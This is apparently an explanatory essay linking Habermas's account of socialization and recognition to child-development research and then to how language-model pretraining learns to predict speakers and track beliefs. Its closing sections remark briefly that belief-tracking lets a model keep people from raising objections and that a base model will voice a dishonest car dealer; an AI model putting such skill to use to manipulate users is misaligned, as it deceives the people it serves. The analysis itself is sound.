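Lena may give excellent reasons for leaving the cakes alone and still take one. Habermas says such gaps between judgment and action are frequent even among perfectly normal people. He thinks a person's moral judgment matches her skill in everyday interaction only if her motives do not interfere when she is under stress. Otherwise she may act, and sometimes judge, below the level she has reached.

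Habermas borrowed his explanation from psychoanalysis. A person who acts against her own clear judgment becomes anxious, and can reduce the anxiety by hiding the conflict from herself. Lena, for example, does this by deciding that cakes are not really stock. Habermas therefore calls people morally good if they remain as competent under stress as they are when nothing is at stake.

The gap between knowing what is right and wanting to do it may even widen as people advance. For a small child who fears punishment, or a believer who expects salvation, the reason to obey is also a motive. Habermas (1998) observes that once morality no longer rests on religion, knowing what is right becomes detached from wanting to do it. Modern societies make up for this partly with law. Axel Honneth explains in *The Normative Individuality of the Other* that Habermas came to think shared morality no longer moved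 people strongly enough to hold a society together, so law, with its sanctions, had to help.

The stages therefore describe competence, and Habermas turns to identity to explain a communicative orientation. If Lena sees herself as someone who deals honestly with others, stealing a cake conflicts with her sense of who she is, even if she is never caught. Psychologists have tried to measure this connection between identity and conduct, while Habermas tried to explain where such an identity comes from.

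### Becoming an individual

In the 1974 lecture, Habermas explains how people can become individuals by taking over the expectations of others, although one might expect this to make them more alike. He describes three forms of identity that a person acquires in turn. A small child has a "natural" identity because her body has boundaries and persists through time. She gains a role identity when she learns to be a daughter, a sister and a pupil. An adolescent who sees that roles can conflict, or may be mere conventions, can no longer define herself by them. She needs an ego identity, the ability to present herself believably as the same person in any role.

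In *Individuation through Socialization* (1988), Habermas explained how other people contribute to this. He first separated being an individual from being distinguishable. A birthmark would distinguish Lena from every other child, just as a serial number distinguishes the digger from every other digger. She is an individual in his sense because she claims to be this particular person, responsible for this particular life, and others accept the claim. He gave the example of the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who set out his whole life in his *Confessions* and wanted readers to recognize him in it, not only to believe the facts.

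When the adult at the nursery asks four-year-old Lena why she took the digger, the adult treats her as someone with reasons of her own, though she is only beginning to be one. By trying to answer such questions often enough, Lena becomes someone who has reasons and can be expected to give them. She grows up with the same language and rules as the other children, but the adult's questions don't dictate her answers, so she forms her own answers and, through them, her own history.

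This leaves Lena dependent on the people who recognize her, and at seventeen they include the staff of the bakery. If they call her disloyal for refusing the cakes, she has to look for recognition elsewhere. Habermas draws here on Mead, who wrote that a person can go against the whole world around him only if he speaks to himself "with the voice of reason" and listens to voices from the past and the future. Lena appeals from the staff to a wider community of everyone who would discuss her refusal without pressure, and who would recognize her as the person she is trying to be. Habermas calls a self that can make this appeal postconventional.

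But this community does not exist, and its imaginary members always agree with the person who imagines them. Cranks also expect future generations to prove them right. Habermas can reply that Lena must put her reasons to real people wherever she can, since he holds that only actual discussion can settle whether a norm is right. But people with different ways of life seldom reach agreement in such discussions. Allen (2008) recounts in *The Politics of Our Selves* that the philosopher Maeve Cooke therefore proposed a more modest standard of autonomy, which requires people to be able to support what they say with reasons, willing to argue, and open to criticism. Lena can meet this standard in the bakery on a Saturday, even if nobody there ends up agreeing with her.

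### Can a person give up communicative action?

Bunchaft argues that Habermas drew on Mead mainly to explain how the self reaches the postconventional level, while Honneth was concerned with the damage a self may suffer as it forms. But Habermas also made a claim about damage in his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, in reply to a sceptic who refuses to give or ask for reasons. He argued that people can choose strategic action on particular occasions but cannot withdraw from communicative action altogether, because they acquire and keep their identities by taking part in it. "In the long run such absence is self-destructive," he wrote, and he named schizophrenia and suicide as possible results.

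On Habermas's account, roughly, Lena became the person she is because others recognized her as someone who can answer for herself, and she still needs their recognition. She can't get it strategically. If she threatens Tom, he may say that she is wonderful, but she will know he said it because of the threat. In a 1974 essay that Allen quotes, Habermas wrote that "recognition ultimately cannot be won by force". Someone who dealt with everyone strategically would therefore cut herself off from the recognition her identity depends on.

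The same essay describes people who manoeuvre against those whose recognition they want. A daughter whose family refuses to recognize her, for example, may defend her identity this way. Because she wants real recognition from them, she must also suppress the fact that there is a conflict. The family goes on talking as if everyone agreed, and the conflict remains unresolved.

Habermas's claim that people *continue* to need recognition is doubtful. Lena learned to walk by holding someone's hands, and no longer needs them. So Habermas has to show separately that an adult's identity suffers without recognition. Prolonged solitary confinement often leaves prisoners anxious and confused, which fits his claim. But it deprives them of all company, honest or otherwise, so it can't show that they need communicative action in particular.

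A swindler who deceives strangers but is candid with his sister presents another difficulty. He has not withdrawn from communicative action, so Habermas's argument gives him no reason to stop deceiving strangers. The argument does predict some strain, because his sister will eventually ask about his work and he must then confess or deceive her too, but people have kept up double lives for decades.

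Habermas could say that a man who manipulates his sister as well, and sleeps soundly, is damaged without noticing it, since nobody knows who he is. But if "damaged" just means that nobody truly recognizes him, the claim is true by definition. To be an empirical claim, it has to predict something further, such as distress or an inability to say what he wants from his life.

The argument makes it plausible that people raised in this way would suffer if they gave up communicative action entirely, but it does not show that they suffer from being strategic much of the time. Honneth describes a milder claim Habermas made about whole societies, that people's ability to see things from each other's point of view begins to fade where markets and bureaucracies take over from mutual understanding. Such a loss of skill through lack of practice is easier to believe than self-destruction and would be easier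 to test.

### Allen's objection

The people Lena depends on for recognition have power over her, and she did not choose them. Suppose her family praises her whenever she gives way to boys. They will answer her, recognize her and ask her for reasons, and she may become a person who gives way and regards this as her own character. Allen argues that Habermas knows upbringing takes place between unequal people but is remarkably untroubled by what this may do to them.

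The American philosopher Nancy Fraser had earlier objected that Habermas used the word "power" only for states and bureaucracies, which implied that families had none. Habermas answered that he had never thought everyday life was free of power. He said that markets and states intrude on everyday life, and that communication can become distorted from within when people pursue hidden strategies under an appearance of agreement. Allen finds this answer insufficient because the intrusion of markets and states does little to explain power that originates in the family. Allen also argues that if unequal power distorts communication, it does so in most families, since most divide work and authority unequally between men and women. People who grow up in such a family may have no reliable way of telling whether their agreements are genuine.

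Allen also draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people become attached to the identities that subordinate them. If Lena's sense of who she is depends on her family's recognition, she has an interest in keeping the arrangement that provides it, whether or not the arrangement is fair. Criticizing the arrangement puts that sense of herself at risk, so being able to reflect on it may not be enough to free her.

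Habermas replied to a similar argument by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He said that if upbringing consisted only of power, nobody could explain how it produces individuals, including the ones who object to it. Allen agrees that there is more to it than power, and criticizes Butler for coming close to denying this. A defender of Habermas can add that an unequal relationship is not necessarily oppressive. The adult at the nursery has far more power than Lena, but when the adult asks for a reason, she invites Lena to ask for one back, and the inequality should end when Lena grows up. This distinguishes the adult from a bully, but it doesn't help if the adult's reason is that girls should share.

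Allen's own solution is that people can find recognition elsewhere. Friends, or a movement such as feminism, may value a woman for her wit and ambition, so losing approval at home is less dangerous for her. Allen thinks recognition between equals is never permanent but can occur at moments within relationships that also involve power. This seems to me the most convincing answer, and Habermas could accept it if he made some concessions.

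 He would have to say that an upbringing produces autonomy only if it also matters who recognizes the child, and for what.

### Six developmental conditions

Habermas never listed what an upbringing has to supply. The 1974 lecture does contain six "basic conceptions", but these are general assumptions about development, such as that it passes through stages and crises. This reference reconstructs the following six conditions from separate passages. Being answered, exchanging roles and taking yes/no positions mainly help to explain communicative competence. The other three help to explain why a competent person would care about using it honestly. The conditions do not guarantee a good result, since a girl whose family teaches her to give way may grow up under nearly all of them.

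1. Being answered. In *Individuation through Socialization*, Habermas holds that a child first relates to herself from the position of someone whom another person addresses. Somebody must therefore respond to her, and to what she in particular has said or done.

2. Exchanging roles. In the 1974 lecture, Habermas says that a child understands roles once she grasps that people can expect each other's expectations. Lena learns this by having been both the child who wants the digger and the child who has it.

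3. Taking yes/no positions. Corchia summarizes a working paper of 1974 in which children acquire shared meanings by repeatedly taking over other people's objections to their wrong uses of symbols. The paper ends with the adolescent who can move from action to discourse, so she must learn to raise objections as well as accept them.

4. Moving from sanctions to reasons. The 1974 lecture describes a child who learns to distinguish a valid norm from the mere fact that somebody wants something. For this she needs adults who give reasons as well as orders, and who follow the norms themselves.

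5. Depending on recognition. The same lecture says that a child's needs come to depend on the affection of those close to her, and later on recognition in larger groups. Habermas's remark that nobody can win recognition by force explains why she cannot simply take it. She has something to lose if she treats people badly.

6. Having a continuing life history. According to the lecture, an adult can form new identities and reconcile them with the ones she has outgrown, so that together they make up one life. What Lena did last week must still count as something she did, and Tom must be able to remind her of it.

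## What studies of children show about the need for interaction

Lena grows up under all six conditions, as most children do, so we can't tell from her case which of them she needs. Most children also have grandparents, but no one thinks children need grandparents to learn to talk.

A condition is usual if most children grow up with it, helpful if they learn more or sooner with it, and necessary if they cannot learn without it. If even one child learns without it, it isn't necessary, though it may still help. Which of these applies also depends on what the child is learning. Lena might pick up the sounds of a language from a recording but still need Tom in order to learn how to argue about a digger.

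Researchers can't raise a child without interaction to see what happens. They can withhold interaction for a few hours while a child learns something small, study children who went without it through misfortune, or compare communities where adults talk to babies a lot with communities where they rarely do. However, the effects of a few hours without interaction may not show what a childhood without it would do, and children who went without interaction have usually lacked other things too.

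### Sounds

Young babies can hear the differences between the speech sounds of any language. Between six and twelve months they become much worse at hearing differences that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes. They randomly assigned 32 babies to twelve 25-minute sessions in either Mandarin or English. In these sessions, native speakers read from children's books, played with toys, looked at the babies and called them by name.

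Ten babies in the Mandarin group and eleven in the English group finished. To test them, the experimenters played one Mandarin consonant repeatedly and sometimes switched to a similar one that English doesn't distinguish from it. A baby who turned her head at the switch saw a toy bear beat a drum or a toy monkey play the cymbals. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. After about five hours of Mandarin, the American babies did about as well as babies raised in Taiwan.

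Kuhl and her colleagues then played recordings of the same speakers and materials to 32 other babies. Half the babies got pictures and sound, and half got sound only. The 28 who finished did no better than the babies who had heard English, although the recordings contained about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions.

The babies also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at 3.5 for live speakers, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. The live speakers may therefore have helped by being interesting, whether or not they responded to the babies. However, video held the babies' attention better than sound alone and still taught them no more. Live and recorded speech were also tested in separate experiments, so the babies were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

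An experiment described in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* comes closer to testing the effect of being answered. Mothers of nine-month-olds responded to their babies' babbling with either a vowel or a simple word. Some babies heard the response when they babbled, and others heard recorded responses that were not timed to their babbling. Only the babies who got a timely response began to babble more like their mothers.

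Babies can recover some other abilities without anyone responding to them. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, babies of eight to ten months became sensitive again to differences between faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. One-year-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents did other things. So interaction helps nine-month-olds learn foreign speech sounds quickly, but these experiments cannot show that it is necessary, because every baby in them had people at home who talked to her each day.

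### Words

Children could learn less from a person in a recording because she is flat or because she does not respond. Video chat separates the two explanations, since a person on video chat is flat but responds. In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months, face to face, over video chat or by recording. The recording showed the experimenter teaching another child over video chat, so she still paused and reacted, but to somebody else. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* gives the example of "meeping", an invented word for an unfamiliar turning action. After the teaching, the children saw two actions side by side, and the experimenters checked whether they looked at the "meeping" one. Only the children whose teacher had responded to them, in person or over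 video chat, learned the verbs.

This result fits Mead's view, but the study had only about a dozen children in each condition. In a larger study, *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) taught a new word to 176 toddlers, varying whether the speaker was in the room or on a screen and whether she responded to the child. They concluded, however, that responsiveness on a screen was not enough for toddlers to learn the word. They suggest that sharing an activity with a speaker may be one way children can tell that what she says is relevant to them. If so, a reply helps a child learn a word only if the child thinks it is relevant to them.

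Toddlers can also learn words from conversations they take no part in. The psychologist Nameera Akhtar and others have tested this in the laboratory. According to *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output*, children of two and a half learned new nouns and verbs by overhearing them, while children of about two learned only the nouns. Two-year-olds learned nouns this way even while busy with something else. But most such experiments, as Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) point out in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, used a single word, often repeated many times in the tone adults use with children, and gave the child little else to attend to, which makes learning easier than it would be from ordinary conversation between adults.

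Foushee and Srinivasan therefore studied babies who overhear far more speech than they receive. They worked with Tseltal Maya families in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. Mothers in these families carry their babies on their backs for most of the day, and adults seldom speak to the babies. For *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) had recorded ten Tseltal children, aged from two months to three years, for a day each. In randomly chosen stretches, people spoke to the child for an average of 3.6 minutes an hour, and to somebody else for 21 minutes. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* puts the Tseltal figure for speech to the child at about a third of the estimate for North American English.

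The figure may be lower still among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Cristia and colleagues (2019) found that people there spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking to children under four. Casillas and her colleagues cite a higher estimate, up to 4.8 minutes, from audio recordings, so these figures depend a good deal on how researchers count.

In Foushee and Srinivasan's first experiment, 21 Tseltal babies aged 5 to 15 months sat on their mothers' laps in front of two pictures. The mother kept her eyes shut and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, such as "where is the squash?" For all eight pairs of everyday nouns, the babies on average looked more at a picture when she named it than when she named the other one. They might have learned these nouns from the small amount of speech addressed to them, so the second experiment used four respectful greetings that adults call out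 to one another but never say to babies. The baby saw two faces, and the mother spoke a greeting that suited only one of them.

After hearing a greeting, the babies looked more at the correct face, but this evidence is weaker. Of the 15 babies with enough data for an individual score, 11 scored above zero, which could be chance (p = 0.118). Another analysis, which used more of the data, gave a highly significant result. But it counted looking time in 20-millisecond slices, and a baby looking at a face in one slice is usually still looking at it in the next, so the result may seem more certain than it is.

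Even if the babies learned none of the greetings, their knowledge of nouns shows that children can start learning words with very little speech addressed to them. Hearing more of this speech still seems to help. In a study of Yucatec Maya children by Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow, reported by Casillas and her colleagues, two-year-olds who heard more varied speech addressed to them, particularly by adults, knew more words almost a year later. According to Foushee and Srinivasan, no study had found that the amount of speech children overhear predicts how much their vocabulary grows.

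More recent work gives overheard speech a larger role, at least when other children are the speakers. *Beyond adult speech*, a January 2026 review, reports that overheard speech from other children is a better predictor of what a child says than either overheard adult speech or speech addressed to the child. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the everyday speech of families in Peru. Casillas herself has warned against concluding too much from the Tseltal results, telling the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that they "do not mean that child-directed speech doesn't matter".

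### Grammar and conversation

Sachs, Bard and Johnson (1981), in *Language learning with restricted input*, studied two hearing brothers whose deaf mother cared for them almost alone and neither spoke nor signed to them. The older boy, aged three years and nine months, had heard speech on television and briefly at nursery school. He could talk, but he was behind for his age and put sentences together in odd ways of his own. His brother, aged one year and eight months, did not speak at all. Their parents' deafness was not the cause of these problems, since deaf parents who sign to their children give them a full language.

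The older boy stopped using odd constructions within five months of the start of an intervention. His speech and school performance were later normal, although language tests still showed some weak areas. The younger boy, who now had his brother to copy, learned to speak normally.

The older boy's history suggests that television can teach a child words but not how to combine them. Kuhl and her colleagues cite a review of research on preschool children that reached a similar conclusion. But the boy was only one child, and besides having no one to answer him, he had heard little speech about anything he could see or touch. Overhearing live conversation might have helped him more than television did.

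The evidence from Tseltal children supports this second explanation. In the recordings by Casillas and colleagues, all five children aged fourteen months or more combined words, which is no later than Western children start. They lived among people who talked to each other about what they were doing, and the children also had some conversation of their own. In the busiest minutes the researchers picked from each recording, people spoke to the child at a rate of 13 minutes an hour, nearly four times the average. So children can begin to combine words with little speech addressed to them, but nobody has shown that they can do so with none. Casillas and her colleagues also acknowledge that the measure is coarse, because it records whether a child combines words but not how well.

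Children who grow up in severe isolation learn language poorly, but their cases can't settle whether interaction is necessary. Berk (2003), in *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language*, notes that the hearing children in such cases had also suffered physical abuse. She studied two other children who came late to a first language, and argues from their cases that children learn language best during an early period. Late learners lacked both exposure to a language and people to use it with, so their cases can't show which lack mattered more.

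Some deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign to them, so they have people to communicate with but no language to learn from. These children invent gestures and combine them with some of the regularity of early child language. Researchers looked for the source of this regularity in the parents' gestures and in how the parents responded, but did not find it there. Children evidently contribute a good deal of grammar themselves.

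None of these studies tests conversation, which matters most for communicative competence. A child may combine words at the usual age and still be unable to say why she took the digger. The closest evidence is about "I" and "you", the words Habermas thought a speaker needs for dialogue. A child who hears "you" only when people speak to her could think it is her name. If she overhears her brother and mother talking, she can notice that each calls the other "you". *Beyond adult speech* reports that younger siblings are thought to learn pronouns faster for this reason. Overhearing others may therefore help a child learn to switch between the roles of speaker and listener, which Habermas explained mainly by the child's own participation in conversation.

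Most Tseltal children are competent speakers by age five, according to Casillas and colleagues. By then they have been taking part in conversations for about four years, so their competence isn't evidence that anyone can learn to converse just by listening.

### Discussion and moral reasoning

When Lena takes Tom's digger at nursery, an adult could simply take it from her and give it back. Psychologists call this power assertion. The adult could also explain what was wrong with taking it, which is called induction. *Talking Good*, a conference paper by Marvin Berkowitz (1991), reviews research on both. In several studies, children whose parents used induction and encouraged them to join family discussions of moral questions reasoned at higher stages on Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. Power assertion was not associated with higher stages, and in some studies it was associated with lower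 ones. One dissertation found no relation between induction and adolescents' moral reasoning.

These studies were correlational. Parents who give reasons also tend to reason at higher stages themselves, and their children may be learning from what the parents say, whether or not anyone discusses it with them. A child who argues well may also prompt her parents to give more reasons. To separate these possibilities, Berkowitz turns to three studies, from 1974 and 1980, that trained parents to discuss moral issues more openly with their children. The children's moral reasoning then developed faster. This is the best evidence that discussion itself has an effect, but Berkowitz gives no figures, and he adds that the training studies show little about which part of the discussion produces this effect.

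Berkowitz and John Gibbs had proposed an answer in 1983. They looked for moments when a speaker responds to the other person's reasoning, for example by restating, extending or criticizing it, and called this transactive discussion. If Tom says he was still playing, Lena does this by answering that he can't have been, because he was on the swings, but not by just repeating that she wants the digger. Berkowitz reports that discussions between peers advanced moral reasoning more when they were more transactive, and that the most productive ones were competitive, with each side trying to win.

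Transactive discussion is close to what Habermas means by taking a yes/no position, since the speaker has to respond to the other person's reason as a reason. But the measure is based on how people happen to argue, and pairs who argue this way may differ in other respects, such as how much they care about the question.

Competitive argument seems to work less well between adolescents and their parents. In a 1982 study by Sally Powers, which Berkowitz describes, transactive discussion with parents was only weakly related to adolescents' moral stage. Moral development was greatest in families whose members listened, encouraged one another, and both gave and asked for opinions. Powers used only some of the transactive categories, so she may have missed part of the effect. But an argument that an adolescent could win against a peer probably feels different against a parent. The Swiss psychologist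 Jean Piaget thought that parents' power limits what children can learn from discussing morality with them. Ann Kruger's studies, also in Berkowitz's review, give him some support, since girls discussed moral questions more assertively with other girls than with their mothers.

*Parent and peer contexts for children's moral reasoning development* (Walker et al., 2000) reports a four-year study of 60 children and adolescents. Each discussed moral conflicts with a parent and, separately, with a friend. The quality of both discussions predicted how fast the young person's moral reasoning developed, though parents and friends had rather different influences. Because the discussions came first, later progress can't have caused them, but children who were already developing quickly might have had better discussions at the start.

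Children learn how to behave by watching as well as by discussing. Berkowitz concludes from research on imitation that they learn more from what adults do than from what adults tell them. An adult who lectures a child about sharing and then jumps the queue for the coffee machine may be teaching the child to jump queues.

### Moral identity and conduct

On Habermas's account, whether Lena leaves the bakery's cakes alone depends partly on her moral identity. Psychologists have measured how closely moral identity correlates with conduct, usually by asking people how important it is to them to be, say, honest or kind.

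Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.25. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 would mean that the two rise exactly together, so 0.22 is small. If researchers ranked 200 people on both measures and the scores followed a bell curve, about 57 of the 100 people in the upper half for moral identity would also be in the upper half for moral behaviour, compared with 50 by chance.

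Even this may be an overestimate, because Hertz and Krettenauer found larger correlations in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, and people who like to think of themselves as honest may also like to report honest behaviour. They also found that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological constructs do. Moral identity is somewhat more closely related to moral emotions than to action. A second meta-analysis, *Linking moral identity with moral emotions* (Lefebvre and Krettenauer, 2019), found a correlation of 0.38 with the moral emotions people say they generally have, and 0.24 with those they have on a particular occasion.

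Habermas expected a gap between judgment and action, so a weak correlation doesn't refute him. But how much someone cares about being moral is a poor guide to what she will do when she is tempted and no one is watching. The correlation also doesn't show where moral identity comes from. Seeing themselves as moral may lead people to behave well, or it may result from their past good behavior.

### Support for the six conditions

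Of the parts of interaction, being answered has the clearest experimental support. Timely responses changed how babies babbled, and in one small study toddlers learned verbs only from a teacher who was responding to them. But babies who are seldom spoken to still learn words, so frequent answers help with word learning but aren't necessary for it. No one knows whether a child could learn to speak if nobody ever answered her.

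The parent-training studies experimentally support the combination of taking yes/no positions and moving from sanctions to reasons. They don't test the two conditions separately, because a parent who learns to discuss moral questions openly both gives more reasons and invites more objections. The evidence for each condition on its own is correlational. Induction and transactive discussion between peers are each associated with higher moral reasoning.

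The evidence that children need to exchange roles is correlational and indirect. Parents who encourage children to consider several points of view tend to have children who reason at higher stages. But considering another person's point of view is not the same as having been in that person's position, and none of these studies compared children who had changed places with children who had only imagined it.

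None of these studies isolates children's dependence on recognition. Berkowitz reports that parental warmth strengthens the link between a parent's style of discipline and a child's moral reasoning, as one would expect if children care more about reasons from people whose regard they want. But a parent can be warm to a child without treating her as someone who must answer for herself. To isolate recognition, an experimenter would have to give two groups of children the same affection and reasons, but let only one group feel that anything depended on their answers.

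The effect of a continuing life history is even harder to isolate, because every child in these studies had one. The toddler who learned "meeping" over video chat, for example, was the same person the next morning, and her parents could ask her about it.

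## What predicting text trains a model to do

Every child in those studies had people who answered her at least some of the time. During pretraining, a language model gets far more language than any child but no interaction. Its successes show how much of communicative competence a learner can pick up from text alone, but because a model isn't a child, they don't prove that Lena could have learned to talk from a radio.

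### The loss

Pretraining changes the weights so as to reduce a number called the loss. For a given text,

loss = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, the logarithm is natural, and the sum runs over every token in the text. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and adds more the closer its probability is to 0. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a low loss means the model gave the whole text a high probability.

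Suppose Lena's answer in the transcript is "Because I wanted it", and count each word as one token. After "Because I", the model gives "wanted" a probability of 0.20 and spreads the other 0.80 over words such as "had", "need" and "saw". The token "wanted" adds −log 0.20, or 1.61, to the loss. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step that way. After many steps, the model gives "wanted" a probability of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the other words, and the token adds 1.39 to the loss.

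A probability of 1 would lower the loss on this transcript even further, but other transcripts continue differently. Imagine a hundred quarrels worded identically up to "Because I", in which 30 children continue with "wanted" and 70 with "had". The model's total loss on that next word is lowest when it gives "wanted" a probability of 0.30 and "had" 0.70. The loss is then about 61, compared with 69 if it gives each word 0.50. Training therefore teaches the model to match how often people say something in a given situation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task roughly as predicting which tokens would most likely come next if the given text were drawn from the public internet.

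### What the loss leaves out

The formula does not take into account whether a statement is true, right or sincere. If Lena had lied and told the adult that Tom gave her the digger, the procedure would have made those words more probable by the same rule. If the typist had written "diger", "diger" would be the correct prediction. A model can still learn that adults object to certain excuses, because in text the objections tend to follow the excuses. Developers judge quality when they choose training documents, but they mostly judge whole documents, so a bad excuse stays in along with the objection to it.

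Nobody answers the model's own words, either. Even if the model had given "found" the highest probability, its next prediction would start from "Because I wanted", the words in the transcript. Training contains nothing about what Tom would have said to "Because I found it".

Pretraining corrects the model trillions of times, far more often than anyone corrects a child. But by the standard of Habermas's argument about rules, these corrections resemble a shove more than they resemble Tom's objection when Lena calls the digger hers, because the model can't dispute the transcript, even when the transcript is wrong.

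The loss also gives every token equal weight, whether it comes from Lena, Tom, the adult or the typist's note "(cries)". Lena took part in the quarrel and knows which person she was, while the model predicts the words of all four without being any of them.

Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, connect this with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between emulation, in which a child reproduces what an adult does, and true imitation, in which the child also grasps what the adult was trying to do. They suggest that pretraining may be emulation, which could help explain why it needs so much text. GPT-3 trained on over 200 billion tokens, about 2,000 times the roughly 100 million words that an average twelve-year-old has encountered.

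### What prediction rewards

The argument for pretraining is that imitation improves a model's predictions only up to a point, and that to predict people's words any better, the model has to keep track of what they believe and want.

Suppose a transcript describes Tom putting the digger in the shed and going indoors for a plaster. While he is away, Lena moves the digger to the sandpit. The next sentence is "Tom came back and looked in the shed". A model that tracks only where the digger is might give "shed" a probability of 0.10, for a loss of 2.30. A model that also tracks what Tom has seen might give it 0.80, for a loss of 0.22. Training therefore favours weights that do the equivalent of considering Tom's point of view, even though nobody has asked the model to do so.

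Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make this argument with a story completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been pursuing it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write this, a model must represent what Linda doesn't know, what David wants, and how he might get it without openly refusing her.

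The same reasoning applies to objections. After "Give it to me", a model that predicts well gives a high probability to Tom's "no", and after "I wanted it", to the adult rejecting the reason. Mead thought Lena had to meet with refusals before she could anticipate one. A model can learn to predict them from other people's quarrels, much as babies learn words from conversations they overhear.

However, a reward for tracking beliefs doesn't guarantee that a model learns to track them. In most stories people look for things where they left them, so a model could predict "shed" correctly from that pattern alone. Researchers have tried to test whether models track beliefs or rely on the pattern.

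### Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to predict and explain what people do from what they believe and want "theory of mind". The usual test is a story like the one about the shed. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that language models might have developed this ability spontaneously, because they passed such tests. Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. In one story, a transparent bag of popcorn was labeled "chocolate", and the model still wrote that the person looking at it believed it contained chocolate.

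Most of this research used chatbots whose makers had already fine-tuned them and disclosed little about how. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing pretraining alone in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They gave 192 short passages to 41 models with publicly available weights, including both base and fine-tuned models. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, either in front of the first character or while he is away. The passage stops partway through a sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the object's original and new locations.

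In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably according to what the character had seen. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Fine-tuning made no significant difference, and one base model was among the best performers, so whatever ability the models had seems to have come mostly from pretraining.

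Trott and colleagues also compared the wordings "John thinks the book is in the" and "John looks for the book in the". People are more inclined to attribute a false belief after "thinks", perhaps because speakers often use the word for beliefs they doubt. The models showed the same inclination, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Text may therefore be enough to teach a model how people use "thinks", but on this evidence it doesn't fully teach a model to work out what John has seen the way people do.

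A follower of Mead might say that the gap exists because the models lack interaction. Trott and colleagues leave this open, since people also have bodies and innate abilities that the models lack. Model size might also explain the gap. The largest models in the main comparison had about 32 billion weights, and commercial models might well do better.

Tests of newer chatbots can show the extent of the ability, though they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a game in which each has a profession and both must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a baker and a gardener might see "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "herbs", which suits both professions. If only the baker knows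 the other player's profession, the baker should choose "spade", because the gardener doesn't know the other player is a baker. If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "time".

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded in the first two situations. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the 14 models succeeded about 20 to 30% of the time, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to reflect on what the other player knew. Most of the models were small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the word lists, which may have helped it. Still, the typical error was to treat private knowledge as shared, and a speaker who does this will give reasons that the hearer cannot assess.

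Models can also fail to recognize what users say they believe. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, found that models correctly answered 80.7% of questions about a third person's beliefs, but only 54.4% of those about beliefs stated in the first person. If a user writes "I believe that whales are fish" and asks whether he believes it, the correct answer is yes, but a model may reply that whales are mammals. A later version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the newest models were over 90% reliable about facts but still had difficulty with sentences beginning "I believe that".

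One would expect these answers from a system that has read about people but has never had a person speak to it. But developers also fine-tune chatbots to correct mistakes, which could produce the same answers.

Models do better at games in which they have to outguess an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The program adapts to what the employee seems to expect, so the employee has to anticipate its reaction. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when prompted to predict the employer's choice first. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to cleverer opponents and did better than people.

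This kind of skill is useful for communication, since a speaker who can't guess what the hearer believes won't find a convincing reason. It is at least as useful for strategic action, which both games require. If pretraining teaches a model what people will object to, it teaches the model both how to answer an objection and how to keep people from raising one.

### A player of many characters

A model that can predict what any speaker will say can also write that speaker's lines. Developers can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by placing a short script before the conversation. The script introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample exchanges, and the model continues with what such an assistant would plausibly write. If the script introduces a dishonest car dealer instead, the same model, with unchanged weights, writes the dealer's lines.

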